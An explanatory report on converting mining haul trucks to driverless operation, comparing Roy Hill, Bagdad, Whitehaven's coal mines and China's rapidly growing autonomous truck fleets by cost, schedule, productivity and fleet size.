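A retrofit first makes a crewed truck drive-by-wire, so that a computer can operate the steering, brakes and throttle through electrical signals. ASI turned to Danfoss, a Danish maker of hydraulics and controls, for this part of the Roy Hill work, according to Robotics &amp; Automation News' *Epiroc orders 77 giant autonomous mining truck systems from ASI* (2020). The truck also needs the positioning system, sensors, radio and onboard computer that any driverless truck carries.

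A converted truck keeps its cab, and a person can still drive it. Freeport-McMoRan's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025) reports that Haul Truck 230, the first Bagdad truck to receive all its equipment, went back to work with its driver, Barry Grove, at the wheel. A mine can therefore keep running while mechanics fit the trucks a few at a time. Each truck returns to crewed work until its part of the mine is ready for driverless operation.

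Roy Hill had ten converted trucks when it began expanding the fleet in March 2023, and 78 by October 2025. It therefore converted 68 trucks in 31 months, or just over two a month. If each truck spent two weeks in the workshop (an invented figure), about one would have been out of service at any time, little more than 1% of the fleet. Converting the trucks should therefore reduce a mine's output very little.

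The equipment itself costs more. Epiroc's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025* lists a 2023 order worth 500 million Swedish kronor, then about $48 million, for the Roy Hill project. Roy Hill planned at the time to convert 96 trucks, which works out to about $500,000 each, the same as Wood Mackenzie's general estimate from 2018. For the 78 trucks it finally converted, the figure would be about $615,000. Roy Hill must have spent more than this in total, since the order came three years into the project. It will also keep paying, because Epiroc expects yearly revenue from the mine.

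### Two makes under one system

Caterpillar and Komatsu developed their systems mainly for their own trucks, but Roy Hill ran Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks on the same roads. Separate systems for each make would have reserved road space independently, so a Caterpillar could have received a permission line across a stretch already reserved for a Hitachi. The mine could have given each make its own roads and excavators, but then a spare truck on one side could not have helped on the other. Instead, it chose a single system that an outside supplier would fit to both makes. The industry calls such a system "OEM-agnostic" (OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer).

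Central software can send destinations and permission lines to Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks in the same form, but carrying them out is harder. A Caterpillar 793F drives its wheels through a gearbox, while a Hitachi EH5000 uses electric motors, so they respond differently to a command to speed up or slow down. The Hitachi is also bigger and needs more room on a bend. Engineers have to tune and test the onboard controls for each model, and the central software needs the right dimensions and stopping distance for every truck. If the stopping distance entered is too short, the software might reserve too little road for the truck to stop in.

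Mining Technology named Hitachi and Wenco, which supplied the mine's dispatching software, as companies that would work with Epiroc and ASI on the conversion. It did not name Caterpillar, which made 54 of the mine's 78 trucks and sells a competing system. A truck's maker knows most about its controls, so if Caterpillar gave no help, Epiroc and ASI had to work out for themselves how to control those trucks.

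They also had to connect Wenco's software, which Roy Hill already used to match trucks with excavators, to Mobius, which controlled which stretch of road each truck could occupy. ASI was still working on the full connection in February 2023, after the first ten trucks had completed their trial, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Leader in autonomous mining announces commercialization of its autonomous haulage system* (2023).

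Epiroc mainly argues that the approach keeps a mine from being locked in to one truck maker. Roy Hill can now buy its next truck from either of two companies, or pay to have a third make adapted. But Roy Hill depends on Epiroc for the software that every truck needs to move. In 2025 Epiroc also completed its purchase of Radlink, which had helped set up the mine's radio network.

Roy Hill's plan for the fleet changed. The 2020 contract covered 77 trucks. By January 2023 the mine intended to convert 96, including 18 Hitachi EH4000s, according to *Roy Hill, Epiroc, and ASI create world's largest autonomous mine* (Owen, 2023). *Roy Hill orders 18 autonomous truck kits from ASI Mining* (Self Drive News) reported that the mine had ordered the kits for those 18. But the fleet Epiroc announced in October 2025 had 54 Caterpillars, 24 Hitachi EH5000s and no EH4000s (Epiroc, 2025). Epiroc gave no reason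 for the change. It called Roy Hill the largest "OEM-agnostic" autonomous mine, a narrower claim than the one in 2023.

### The order of work

Both mines prepared their sites before running driverless trucks. In such a conversion, staff survey the roads to make the digital map and rebuild those that are too narrow. Bagdad widened its roads, according to Pitts (2026) in Skillings. It also built two tunnels so light vehicles could reach other parts of the mine without entering the autonomous zone. A tunnel costs far more than a gated crossing, but it permanently removes one place where a pickup could meet a driverless truck.

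The radio network has to be ready before the trucks are, because a driverless truck stops when it loses its connection. Bagdad upgraded its network and built a new command centre at the mine. Roy Hill had less to build, since it already ran much of its operation from a control room in Perth, about 1,100 kilometres away, and could supervise the trucks from there.

Mines can easily underestimate the work of equipping other vehicles. Every grader, water cart and pickup that enters the zone needs its own transmitter and site awareness display. Roy Hill planned for more than 200 such vehicles, at least two for every haul truck. Unlike a haul truck, a pickup without its equipment cannot keep working as before once the zone covers the whole mine. Its driver must stay out or have an escort.

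Freeport-McMoRan trained everyone whose job involved driving in the pit. Trainees sat in a simulated Ford F-250 pickup with wraparound screens and drove among virtual driverless trucks through a copy of Bagdad, built from video, photographs and drone footage of the mine. The practice helps experienced drivers unlearn habits from crewed roads, such as radioing the next truck or looking for a wave from its cab. Lakshmi Anitha, who leads Epiroc's training team for driverless haulage, told Evans that the biggest gap was usually in mindset and decision-making, and seldom in technical ability.

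Driverless work then starts in a closed area. At Bagdad, Freeport-McMoRan planned to begin with two trucks in February 2025 and check that they stopped for obstacles, kept to their routes and drove at the right speeds. Crewed trucks would supply the ore from the rest of the mine, so a failed test would reduce production only slightly. Roy Hill's first area was larger, with ten trucks and two excavators working day and night. The trucks carried both ore and waste, and met other vehicles at intersections, dumps and loading points.

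The mine then enlarges the driverless area in steps. Bagdad planned to move four trucks into a pushback, a slice of the pit wall that miners dig away to widen the pit, and to follow with a larger pushback if that went well. Driverless and crewed trucks would work next to each other for a while, with their movements coordinated to limit encounters. With each enlargement, more of the trucks already fitted for driverless work switch over to it, and the crewed area shrinks. Running two separate fleets makes haulage less flexible, which becomes a bigger problem if the mine stays divided for long.

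By August 2025 all 33 of Bagdad's driverless trucks were running, according to Pitts. Seven crewed trucks remained in a separate area, and Freeport-McMoRan planned to retire rather than convert them at the end of the year. The mine could probably do without them, because the company had forecast that the 33 driverless trucks would handle more than 95% of its haulage.

### Where the time went

Roy Hill's 2020 contract provided for a trial of up to eight trucks, followed by conversion of the full fleet from mid-2021. Epiroc says continuous driverless operation only began in July 2021. The trial, with ten trucks, lasted until about the end of 2022, and the wider conversion started in March 2023, some 20 months late. Epiroc then expected the project to run until 2024, according to KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world's largest single autonomous mine*.

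About a year later, in October 2025, Epiroc announced that it had converted all 78 trucks "from manual to fully driverless", but only 60 were in driverless use. Epiroc still had to deploy the other 18 and finish the communications equipment on the mine's other vehicles. Evans dates the completed conversion to late 2025.

Epiroc gives no reason for the delay in its published timeline. The most likely reason is that Roy Hill had bought a system still in development. ASI did not put the system on general sale until February 2023, three years after the contract, and used the Roy Hill trial to prove that it worked. Western Australia also kept its borders largely closed from April 2020 to March 2022, which may have slowed the project because some of its engineers were in Utah.

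Preparation took up most of the conversion at Bagdad. Freeport-McMoRan announced a three-year project in October 2023, and 14 months later it had fully equipped two trucks. The command centre and tunnels were nearly complete in January 2025. The company then put the other 31 trucks into driverless service by August, a rate of almost four a month. It had aimed to finish between October and December, so the haulage changeover ran slightly ahead of plan.

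| | Roy Hill | Bagdad |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks | 54 Caterpillar, 24 Hitachi | 33 Caterpillar |
| System | Epiroc (formerly ASI Mining) | Caterpillar |
| Agreement | February 2020 | October 2023 |
| First schedule | Full conversion to start in mid-2021 | Three years in all |
| First driverless trucks | July 2021 | February 2025 (planned) |
| All driverless trucks running | Late 2025 | August 2025 |
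| Slowest part | Proving the system, then equipping other vehicles | Roads, tunnels, network and command centre |
| Gain reported | 15% more production from the first ten trucks | 10,000 fewer idle hours a year (forecast) |

Caterpillar's system had been in commercial use since 2013, and Bagdad needed it on only one make of truck. Those two advantages probably explain much of why Bagdad converted faster than Roy Hill. Bagdad also had less than half as many trucks, so the comparison can't show how much of Roy Hill's delay came from using more than one make.

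### What the two mines gained

ASI reported that Roy Hill's first ten driverless trucks achieved 115% of crewed production. That 15% gain is believable because it is close to Rio Tinto's 12% and matches the top of Fortescue's 13% to 15% range. But ASI supplied the system and published the figure in the announcement that put it on sale, without specifying whether it compared output per hour or over a longer period. The ten trucks also worked in their own zone under close attention from the project team. Epiroc has since claimed better use of equipment across the mine but has not given a percentage.

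Epiroc has mostly published totals for the full fleet. By January 2026, the trucks had moved more than 300 million tonnes in over 1.2 million trips, according to Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026). They had driven seven million kilometres. An average trip therefore carried about 250 tonnes and covered just under six kilometres there and back. By November, the trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

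The increase of 200 million tonnes in ten months works out at about three million tonnes, or 12,000 trips, a year for each of the 78 trucks. Judging by their tonnage, Rio Tinto's driverless trucks made a similar number of trips a year before 2018, so Roy Hill's converted trucks seem to do about as many trips as trucks equipped for driverless work at the factory. However, a crewed truck working 5,800 hours a year at two loads an hour would make almost as many, 11,600, and the totals are too rounded for a precise comparison. In June 2026 Epiroc (2026) still gave the total as more than 350 million tonnes, which was probably out of date.

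*Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (Shahid, 2026) reports that the mine has shipped more than 500 million tonnes of ore since 2015. Crewed trucks must have hauled most of that ore. This total is separate from the 500 million tonnes that driverless trucks moved over five years, which includes waste rock.

Roy Hill's sales did not rise as the driverless fleet grew. Argus' *Australia's Hancock to cut Roy Hill iron ore production* (2026) estimates that the mine shipped 66.6 million tonnes in 2023 and 63.7 million in 2024. Shipments were 61.6 million tonnes in the year to June 2025, when record rain and a cyclone interrupted work. Bad weather or a limit elsewhere in the mine, on the railway or at the port could hide a gain from the trucks. Any benefit is more likely to appear in the cost per tonne, which Epiroc's announcements do not give.

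Roy Hill now has less use for extra truck hours. In June 2026 Hancock announced a mine plan that reduces digging there, mainly by leaving more waste rock in the ground, while keeping output above 63 million tonnes a year and extending the mine's life by ten years. AAP's *Gina Rinehart's flagship iron ore mine lays off workers* cites a newspaper report that more than 150 of about 2,800 jobs would go. Hancock, which three years earlier had hurried the conversion because of a shortage of workers, attributed the cuts to the mine plan.

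Bagdad's results are harder to judge because Pitts gives no output or cost figures for the mine since the changeover. The 10,000 idle hours therefore remain a forecast. Freeport-McMoRan kept more than 200 haul truck drivers employed, some of them operating shovels or supporting the new system. Drivers' pay was the largest saving in the worked example for a Pilbara mine, but at Bagdad the company saves that pay only where a former driver fills a job it would otherwise have hired someone else to do.

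## Maules Creek and Daunia: mines where the gains did not come

Whitehaven Coal, an Australian company, has run driverless trucks at two coal mines and had trouble at both. At Maules Creek in New South Wales, it converted about 60% of the trucks to driverless operation and then went back to drivers. At Daunia in Queensland, the haul fleet is fully driverless, but in August 2025 Whitehaven said the fleet still did not match a crewed one. Anglo American, a London-based miner, studied driverless trucks for a third Australian coal mine, Dawson, and decided to overhaul its old trucks instead.

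### What Whitehaven expected at Maules Creek

In July 2018 Whitehaven agreed to install Hitachi's first commercial driverless fleet at Maules Creek. The fleet started work in March 2020 with six 300-tonne trucks and one excavator, according to International Mining's *Whitehaven Coal moves into final year of AHS development at Maules Creek*. It mainly moved overburden, the rock above the coal. Whitehaven planned to add a large excavator and its trucks every six months, as long as performance met targets, and to have up to 45 driverless trucks within three years. It had 28 by June 2023.

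Jamie Frankcombe, then the company's chief operating officer, told investors in 2019 that truck makers and mine owners had spoken of productivity gains of 15% to 20% without publishing the details behind them. Frankcombe's own forecast was unusually specific. Whitehaven would gain A$3.70 to A$4.10 on each tonne of saleable coal:

| Source of the gain | A$ per tonne of saleable coal |
|---|---|
| Fewer staff, after paying fees for the system | 1.40 |
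| Higher productivity, which spreads fixed costs over more coal | 0.90–1.10 |
| Less spending on equipment | 1.40–1.60 |

Only the first line of the forecast gain came directly from removing drivers. The other lines, about two-thirds of the total, also depended on expanding the mine from 11.7 million to 16 million tonnes of coal a year. The equipment saving also depended partly on new ways of blasting and dumping rock.

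### How separate fleets used up the pit

Output at Maules Creek instead fell 15% to 9.6 million tonnes in the financial year that ended in June 2023. Whitehaven blamed labour shortages, bad weather and water in the pit, and congestion. It attributed the congestion to having few places to dump rock while keeping crewed and driverless trucks apart.

When crewed and driverless trucks must stay apart, each fleet needs its own roads and dumps, and neither can use the other's dumps even when they are not in use. If a dump closes so that a dozer can level it, the fleet that uses it has to queue or drive to a more distant one. Its trucks then get back to the excavator late, and the excavator stands idle. The mine removes overburden more slowly, so it uncovers less coal.

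Suppose, as an invented example, that two fleets of equal size have two dumps, each closed independently for a fifth of the time, and that one open dump can handle three-quarters of all the trucks. If each fleet has its own dump, each fleet stops for a fifth of the time, and the mine moves 80% of the rock it could. If the fleets share the dumps, all the trucks work during the 64% of the time when both dumps are open, and three-quarters of them work during the 32% when only one is open. The mine then moves 88% of the rock it could, so keeping the fleets separate reduces the rock moved by about 9%.

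Sharing helps in this example only because each dump has room to spare and the two close at different times. Rain that closes both at once would cause the same loss whether or not the fleets shared them.

The loss from running driverless and crewed trucks together is likely to be greatest when the two fleets are similar in size. Six driverless trucks need only a small part of the mine, and a fully driverless fleet has no crewed haul trucks to avoid. In June 2023 Maules Creek had 28 driverless trucks and about 19 crewed ones. It ran both fleets for about four years, whereas Bagdad went from its first driverless trucks to a fully driverless fleet in about six months.

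### Labour and weather

Labour shortages affected Maules Creek despite its driverless trucks, because the mine still needed crews for its other trucks and for its excavators, dozers and graders. The driverless and crewed trucks ran as separate fleets, so a driverless truck couldn't fill in for a crewed one that had no driver. The shortages also affected Whitehaven's other mines, according to *Driverless truck issues reduce coal production*, a Mining Review article about a cut in the company's forecast in early 2023.

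Tarrawonga, a smaller Whitehaven mine in the same region, took no part in the trial, so comparing it with Maules Creek is a rough way to separate these causes. Whitehaven Coal's *Quarterly Report (Q3 FY24)* (2024) shows that in the nine months to March 2024, when labour and weather had improved, output was 21% higher than a year earlier at Tarrawonga and 42% higher at Maules Creek. If better conditions had lifted Maules Creek's output by the same 21%, it would have produced about 7.5 million tonnes, rather than the 8.8 million it did produce. Less congestion could explain the other 1.3 million tonnes, but so could a richer part of the mine plan, and one small mine is a weak basis for comparison.

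The recovery also began before the drivers returned. Whitehaven's totals imply that Maules Creek produced about 3.4 million tonnes in the June quarter of 2023, 50% more than in the previous quarter. It averaged three million tonnes a quarter in the second half of 2023, while the trial was still running. In the June quarter of 2024, with drivers in every truck, it produced 2.6 million. The use and later removal of driverless trucks therefore cannot fully explain the slump and recovery. Whitehaven had been working on how the driverless and crewed fleets interacted, and planned to have two large excavators work only with crewed trucks on both coal and waste. Those changes may have relieved some of the congestion.

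Since then the mine's output has returned to its old level but has not grown. It was 11.5 million tonnes in the 2025 financial year, according to Whitehaven Coal's *June 2025 (Q4 FY25) Quarterly Production Report* (2025), and 11.7 million in 2026, the same as in 2019. Paul Flynn, Whitehaven's managing director, still complained in August 2025 that too much machinery was working in too little space. He hoped to get close to 13 million tonnes a year by turning the pit to run north to south, which would spread the fleet along a longer face. The pit was too tight for crewed trucks as well, and dividing it between two fleets made the crowding worse.

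### Why Whitehaven went back to drivers

Whitehaven ended the trial in the March quarter of 2024. Flynn said the decision "was influenced by the fact that we do have labour available to us", according to AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine*. The trade press had focused more on productivity. Mining Review blamed the trucks for lost output in a 2023 headline, and International Mining reported that Whitehaven expected development to keep constraining production for another year.

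The two explanations are compatible. A company short of drivers may accept a less productive driverless truck because a conventional one would sit parked. Once the company can hire drivers, the driverless truck has to compete on output and cost. If the Hitachi trucks had delivered the forecast gains, cheaper hiring would have been a poor reason to give them up. Whitehaven had also said in advance that the decision would depend on the success of the last year of development.

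The high coal price made lost output especially expensive. Maules Creek sells about eight million tonnes a year, so the forecast staff saving of A$1.40 a tonne would have been worth about A$11 million a year. Whitehaven's coal sold for an average of A$400 a tonne in the March quarter of 2023. At that price, 28,000 tonnes, about a third of one per cent of annual sales, would have brought in as much as the whole saving. The mine could dig up the delayed coal later, but a year afterwards the average price had fallen to A$219.

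### Daunia: a full fleet that fell short

Whitehaven bought two Queensland coal mines, Daunia and Blackwater, from an alliance of BHP and Mitsubishi in April 2024. Daunia already had driverless Caterpillar trucks. Their output disappointed Whitehaven and contributed to weak results from its Queensland mines, according to Mining Monthly's *Automation disappoints for Whitehaven*.

Flynn was more positive in Whitehaven Coal's *Full Year FY25 Financial Results Investor Call Transcript* (2025), saying that the system was "delivering a good step up". But he said it "still needs to get to manned equivalent basis", and Whitehaven was pressing Caterpillar to help. On the same call, a Goldman Sachs analyst who had visited in June praised the truck fleet. The fleet may well have been improving, but by Whitehaven's account it still performed below crewed trucks, and so fell short of Rio Tinto's 12% gain.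 Flynn did not say how large the gap was.

The result at Daunia is harder to explain than the one at Maules Creek, because Caterpillar's system was already well established and Daunia had no crewed haul fleet to keep separate from the driverless one. Whitehaven Coal's *Strong operational performance together with diversification and scale benefits delivered in FY25* (2025) lists higher productivity from the system as a priority for the following year but does not explain what was limiting it.

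Coal output rose by 6% that year, from 5.8 million tonnes to 6.2 million. The quarterly figures below, in millions of tonnes, largely reflect the weather and digging conditions.

| Quarter | Coal mined | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.23 | Disrupted by weather |
| June 2025 | 1.53 | Recovery from the wet quarter |
| September 2025 | 1.45 | Wet at the start |
| December 2025 | 1.61 | Good weather and mining conditions |
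| March 2026 | 1.45 | Wet season |
| June 2026 | 1.70 | Favourable mining conditions |

The June 2026 quarter was Daunia's best of the nine since Whitehaven took over. Whitehaven Coal's *June 2026 (Q4 FY26) Quarterly Production Report* (2026) attributes the result to favourable mining conditions. In Whitehaven Coal's *June Quarterly Production Report Investor Call Transcript* (2026), Flynn added that hauls were short because the mine had been digging close to its infrastructure. A truck on a short haul makes more trips an hour whether or not it has a driver, so the extra coal is weak evidence that the driverless system had improved.

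In Whitehaven Coal's *Full Year FY26 Financial Report Investor Call Transcript* (2026), Flynn called Daunia's year outstanding but wanted "more progress" on the driverless system's productivity over the next 12 months. The mine was moving into its southern area, where hauls are longer and more rock covers the coal. Flynn expected Daunia's output to fall temporarily and did not plan to add equipment.

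With a fixed fleet, longer hauls make each truck's productivity more important. If a round trip lengthened from 20 minutes to 25 (invented figures), each truck would make 2.4 trips an hour instead of three, and the fleet would need 25% more working hours to move the same rock. Driverless trucks that worked through breaks and shift changes could supply some of those hours, but that gain has not yet appeared at Daunia.

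### Dawson: overhauling the old trucks

Anglo American studied automation at Dawson, in central Queensland, when the mine's 23 Caterpillar trucks were nearing the end of their working lives. The study found driverless trucks uneconomic there, according to QMEB's *Central Queensland coal mine ditches driverless trucks*, from about 2019. The company itself was milder, saying that driverless trucks could improve the fleet's performance but that it would put other measures first.

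Anglo American chose between overhauling the trucks it had and buying new ones with a driverless system. At $5 million each, the price assumed in the Pilbara example, 23 new trucks would cost $115 million before any spending on the system. The study therefore doesn't show that automation alone would have lost money, only that the age of a fleet can decide whether a company automates. A company that would rather repair its trucks to run for a few more years has little reason to build a control room and radio network for them.

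### Conditions that weaken the case

Short hauls raise a mine's output, but they can make driverless trucks compare poorly with crewed ones. If a driverless truck loses one minute lining up at the excavator and the dump, that is 5% of a 20-minute cycle but only 2.5% of a 40-minute one. Frequent route changes add more delay, because driverless trucks can't use a new road until staff have mapped it.

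Rain reduces the value of the extra hours, because running through lunch breaks gains nothing while the road is shut. If wet weather closes a mine for a tenth of the year, driverless trucks lose about a tenth of their extra hours, but the control room costs the same. Daunia's output fell 18% from the previous quarter in the wet March quarter of 2025. It fell only 10% in the same season a year later, and Whitehaven Coal's *March 2026 (Q3 FY26) Quarterly Production Report* (2026) attributes the smaller drop to better planning and water management. Blackwater's output fell 35% in that second wet season, but Flynn said rain had affected Blackwater much more than Daunia, so the difference doesn't show that driverless trucks lose less output to rain.

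A short mine life leaves little time to recover the upfront investment, and delays shorten that time further. Whitehaven worked on the Maules Creek system for about four years after hauling began and never reached a full driverless fleet. At a mine with five or six years left, a trial that long would have taken up most of the remaining life.

Truck makers dispute that a mine needs a large fleet to benefit from driverless trucks. In 2022 Caterpillar said that early adopters had more than 70 trucks, but that driverless haulage was becoming economic at mines with fewer than 15. Its example was Rhyolite Ridge, a planned lithium and boron mine in Nevada, where it planned to extend its system to a smaller, 139-tonne class of truck. A new mine like this is an easier case than Maules Creek or Dawson, because its owner has to buy trucks anyway, can lay out the roads for driverless ones, and has no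 crewed haul fleet to work around.

The claim is plausible where wages are high. Under the Pilbara example's assumptions, 14 driverless trucks would save about $3.5 million a year over 14 crewed ones. The starting cost would be about $14 million, based on Wood Mackenzie's estimate of $500,000 a truck and Brundrett's allowance of $6.7 million for a small mine's network and set-up. At BHP's higher rate per truck, it would be $22 million. The mine would recover its money in roughly four to six and a half years, provided that each driverless truck moved as much rock as a crewed one. Daunia's driverless trucks were not yet doing so by August 2025.

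## China's coal mines: the largest national fleet

China's open-pit coal mines have adopted driverless trucks faster than mines anywhere else. GlobalData, a market research company, counted 562 driverless trucks in China in July 2024 and 927 in Australia, Mining Technology reported. A year later China had 2,090, ahead of Australia with 1,024, Canada with 344 and Chile with 208. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420, more than all of Canada. By July 2026 China had 3,843 of the world's 5,684 driverless trucks, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The fleets outside China had grown by 99 trucks over the previous year.

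### When China took the lead

China probably passed Australia earlier than GlobalData's counts suggest. In January 2026, a supplier of electric driverless trucks published a draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's HKEXnews site. The prospectus lists about 2,200 active trucks from China's five largest suppliers in December 2024, more than twice Australia's fleet.

The supplier's figure of 584 "active" trucks is doubtful, because the supplier was raising money and 584 is also the total it had ever shipped. The other four suppliers had about 1,640 trucks, of which they had shipped about 1,000 during 2024. If they shipped evenly through the year, they had more than 1,100 by July, when GlobalData counted 562 in the whole country. So part of the jump in GlobalData's next count was probably trucks that were already at work.

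### Why the totals disagree

Published totals of China's driverless haul trucks in mid-2026 range from 3,843 to nearly 8,500. The highest, from state broadcaster CCTV's *矿山生产向绿向智转型 无人驾驶矿卡海内外订单纷至沓来* (2026), counts every driverless system that suppliers had shipped. Nearly 6,000 of those were operating. CCTV does not explain the difference of about 2,500, which may include trucks not yet in use and trucks already retired. Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026) reports more than 4,000 in operation at the end of 2025.

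| Date | Driverless trucks in China | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 2,200 | "Active" trucks of the five largest suppliers |
| July 2025 | 2,090 | Trucks GlobalData tracked |
| December 2025 | More than 4,000 | Trucks in operation |
| June 2026 | Nearly 6,000 | Trucks in operation |
| June 2026 | Nearly 8,500 | All systems shipped to date |
| July 2026 | 3,843 | Trucks GlobalData tracked |

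GlobalData lists trucks by mine, brand and model, so it can miss unannounced fleets. It listed only 305 Rio Tinto trucks in July 2025, although the BBC had reported more than 360 about a year earlier. But its totals also include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. The figure of 6,000 is probably more accurate for China, even though CCTV does not say who compiled it.

Suppliers' totals are also hard to compare. EACON, a Chinese firm that supplies driverless systems for several makes of truck, had more than 3,100 trucks running at the end of June 2026, according to Economic Daily's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026). A week later, International Mining's *EACON lists in Hong Kong and looks to accelerate innovation growth* (2026) gave a figure of more than 2,500, which may have come from an old company description. EACON's rival CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August, according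 to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026).

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck, a 290-tonne model, at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines in April 2026. That total includes only its largest classes of truck. Its customers' driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes since 2008, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Skillings warns against adding such totals together, because some companies count trucks delivered, while others count trucks commissioned or merely ordered. One of the largest figures cited is from an agreement for 800 electric trucks in Xinjiang, in China's far west, which the manufacturer, Tonly, had yet to deliver.

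### Carrying capacity

A Chinese driverless truck carries about a third as much as a large Pilbara truck. Yutong's driverless trucks are mostly in the 60- to 100-tonne classes, according to CCTV Finance's *六年暴涨近百倍”！国产“钢铁巨兽”，迎来爆发期* (2026), and Tonly's Xinjiang order includes a 90-tonne model. The table below uses assumed averages of 90 tonnes in China and 250 tonnes elsewhere. Australia's total of 1,123 trucks is based on the assumption that all 99 trucks added outside China in the year to July 2026 went to Australia.

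| Fleet, mid-2026 | Trucks | Assumed payload (tonnes) | One load from every truck (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GlobalData's count | 3,843 | 90 | 346,000 |
| China, CCTV's count | 6,000 | 90 | 540,000 |
| Australia | 1,123 | 250 | 281,000 |
| All countries except China | 1,841 | 250 | 460,000 |

On these assumptions, China now leads Australia in capacity as well as in number of trucks, but its lead in capacity is recent. In July 2025, by GlobalData's count, China's trucks could carry 188,000 tonnes at once and Australia's could carry 256,000. If the average Chinese payload were below 73 tonnes, Australia would still be ahead by GlobalData's count. Counts of China's trucks differ too much to show whether they can carry more than the rest of the world's combined.

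### Yimin: a hundred trucks without cabs

Yimin, in Inner Mongolia, is China's second-largest open-pit coal mine and can produce 35 million tonnes a year. Its owner, the state power company Huaneng, began trials in 2020 with converted diesel trucks, according to Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet* (2025). In May 2025 Huaneng began operating 100 battery-electric trucks that have no cab and carry 90 tonnes each. It developed them with the machinery maker XCMG and with Huawei, which supplied the driving software and helped build the radio network. Mining Technology reported a plan to expand the fleet to more than 300 trucks within three years.

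People still operate the excavators. In *绿色智能新标杆*, Zhang describes how an empty truck parks at a waiting point until the excavator operator presses a button to call it in. The truck then lines itself up. Once it is full, the operator presses another button, and the truck sounds its horn and leaves.

The trucks use 5G-A, an upgraded form of the 5G mobile network, which can carry 500 megabits of data a second from the pit with a delay of 20 milliseconds. A truck at its top speed of 50 km/h moves 28 centimetres in that time. The capacity is mainly useful for video, which lets the mine steer a stranded truck remotely, since nobody can climb in and drive it. The trucks also report changes in the pit as they drive, and Huawei says its software updates the map within minutes.

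Winter temperatures at the mine can fall to –48.5°C. The mine's director, Shu Yingqiu, said the trucks can work at –40°C, according to CCTV News' *我国首个百台级纯电动无人矿卡集群投运* (2025). Shu said this in May, as the full fleet started work, so the claim must have been based on earlier tests.

Snow also limits how fast a truck can safely go. Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks Launched* gives the sensors' range as up to 40 metres in heavy snow, sandstorms or darkness. By the Western Australian formula, a truck at 50 km/h that starts braking after half a second needs 28 metres to stop on a good dry road. If snow cut the friction factor to 0.2, the truck would need 56 metres, which is more than the sensors' range. It would have to slow to about 40 km/h to stop within that range.

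Shu put each truck's transport efficiency at 120% of manual operation. Huawei reports the same figure for 2024, up from 87% in early tests. Neither defines efficiency, and both had a stake in the project. According to Electrek, the comparison was with diesel trucks driven by people. If so, the 20% gain also includes any effect of switching to electric drive. The evidence from before the launch was also limited, as nine electric trucks had moved 1.3 million cubic metres of earth, or about 3,400 full loads each. A driverless truck at Roy Hill would haul that many loads in less than four months.

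Other Chinese mines report smaller gains or none. An iron ore company in Tangshan told CCTV that its 43 driverless trucks moved about 10% more than conventional ones. At Shengli East No. 2, an Inner Mongolian coal mine with 260 driverless trucks, a project management employee told Economic Daily that efficiency was about the same as with drivers. The Shengli account is more persuasive because the mine had little reason to understate its success.

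### Why the trucks are small

Malykhanov and Vosloo found that removing drivers makes small trucks more competitive, and the saving in pay is large compared with the price of a Chinese truck. According to the supplier's prospectus on HKEXnews, an ordinary mining truck costs about 1.5 million yuan and has two or three drivers, each earning nearly 200,000 yuan a year. Drivers' pay therefore comes to roughly 25% to 40% of the truck's price every year, compared with about 8% in the Pilbara example.

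Small trucks also need narrower roads, which lets the mine leave more waste rock in the pit walls. Yimin's trucks are 4.3 metres wide, so a two-lane road would be 15 metres across by the Western Australian rule, half the width that the largest trucks require. But the mine needs about three of them to replace one 290-tonne Komatsu, which means keeping three sets of sensors clean and lining up three trucks under the excavator instead of one.

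### Batteries

Electric drive has spread along with driverless operation. About a quarter of the driverless trucks shipped in China in 2024 ran on batteries alone, according to the same prospectus, and in Xinjiang the share among new driverless trucks has exceeded 90% since 2025. EACON told CCTV that more than 99% of its trucks were "new energy" vehicles, a Chinese category that also includes some hybrids. *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026) reported that EACON's battery-electric installations had passed 1,500 by October 2026. That is about half of its fleet.

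Trucks that work day and night have little time to charge, so an automatic station at Yimin swaps their batteries in six minutes. A fully loaded truck can travel about 60 kilometres on one battery, close to the 66 kilometres implied by Huawei's figures for battery size and energy use. At an average of 20 km/h, assumed here for illustration, a battery would last three hours. A full charge takes up to an hour, so waiting for one would leave the truck idle for up to a quarter of the time. Swapping reduces that to about 3%, not counting the trip to the station or any queue. The mine needs spare batteries, but it can charge them when electricity is cheap.

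Larger electric trucks are now arriving. In July 2026 State Power Investment Corporation, another state power company, began using a 136-tonne model at its South open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia. The truck can drive in either direction, so it can leave an excavator without turning round. A conventional driverless truck has to reverse into position, and staff at the mines Haight and Burgess-Limerick studied said detection was poor in reverse. Bao and Wu (2026), in *全国首台百吨级纯电双向无人驾驶矿用自卸车投运*, report energy costs per unit of output 65% below those of a diesel truck of the same size. That figure excludes the price of the battery and the charging station.

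### Software firms and state policy

In China, specialist firms often supply the driverless system and some also run the trucks, whereas a mining company in the Pilbara usually owns its trucks and buys the system from their maker. A firm that runs the fleet charges the mine for the volume of rock moved, so it bears much of the loss if the trucks perform badly. EACON partly uses this model. CiDi sells equipment and software to mines, and its partners build the trucks, according to Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026).

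Reuters also reports that one person using CiDi's system can monitor about 100 trucks, four times as many as a Rio Tinto controller looks after. The comparison may overstate CiDi's advantage, because it leaves out any staff who help stranded trucks or maintain the map.

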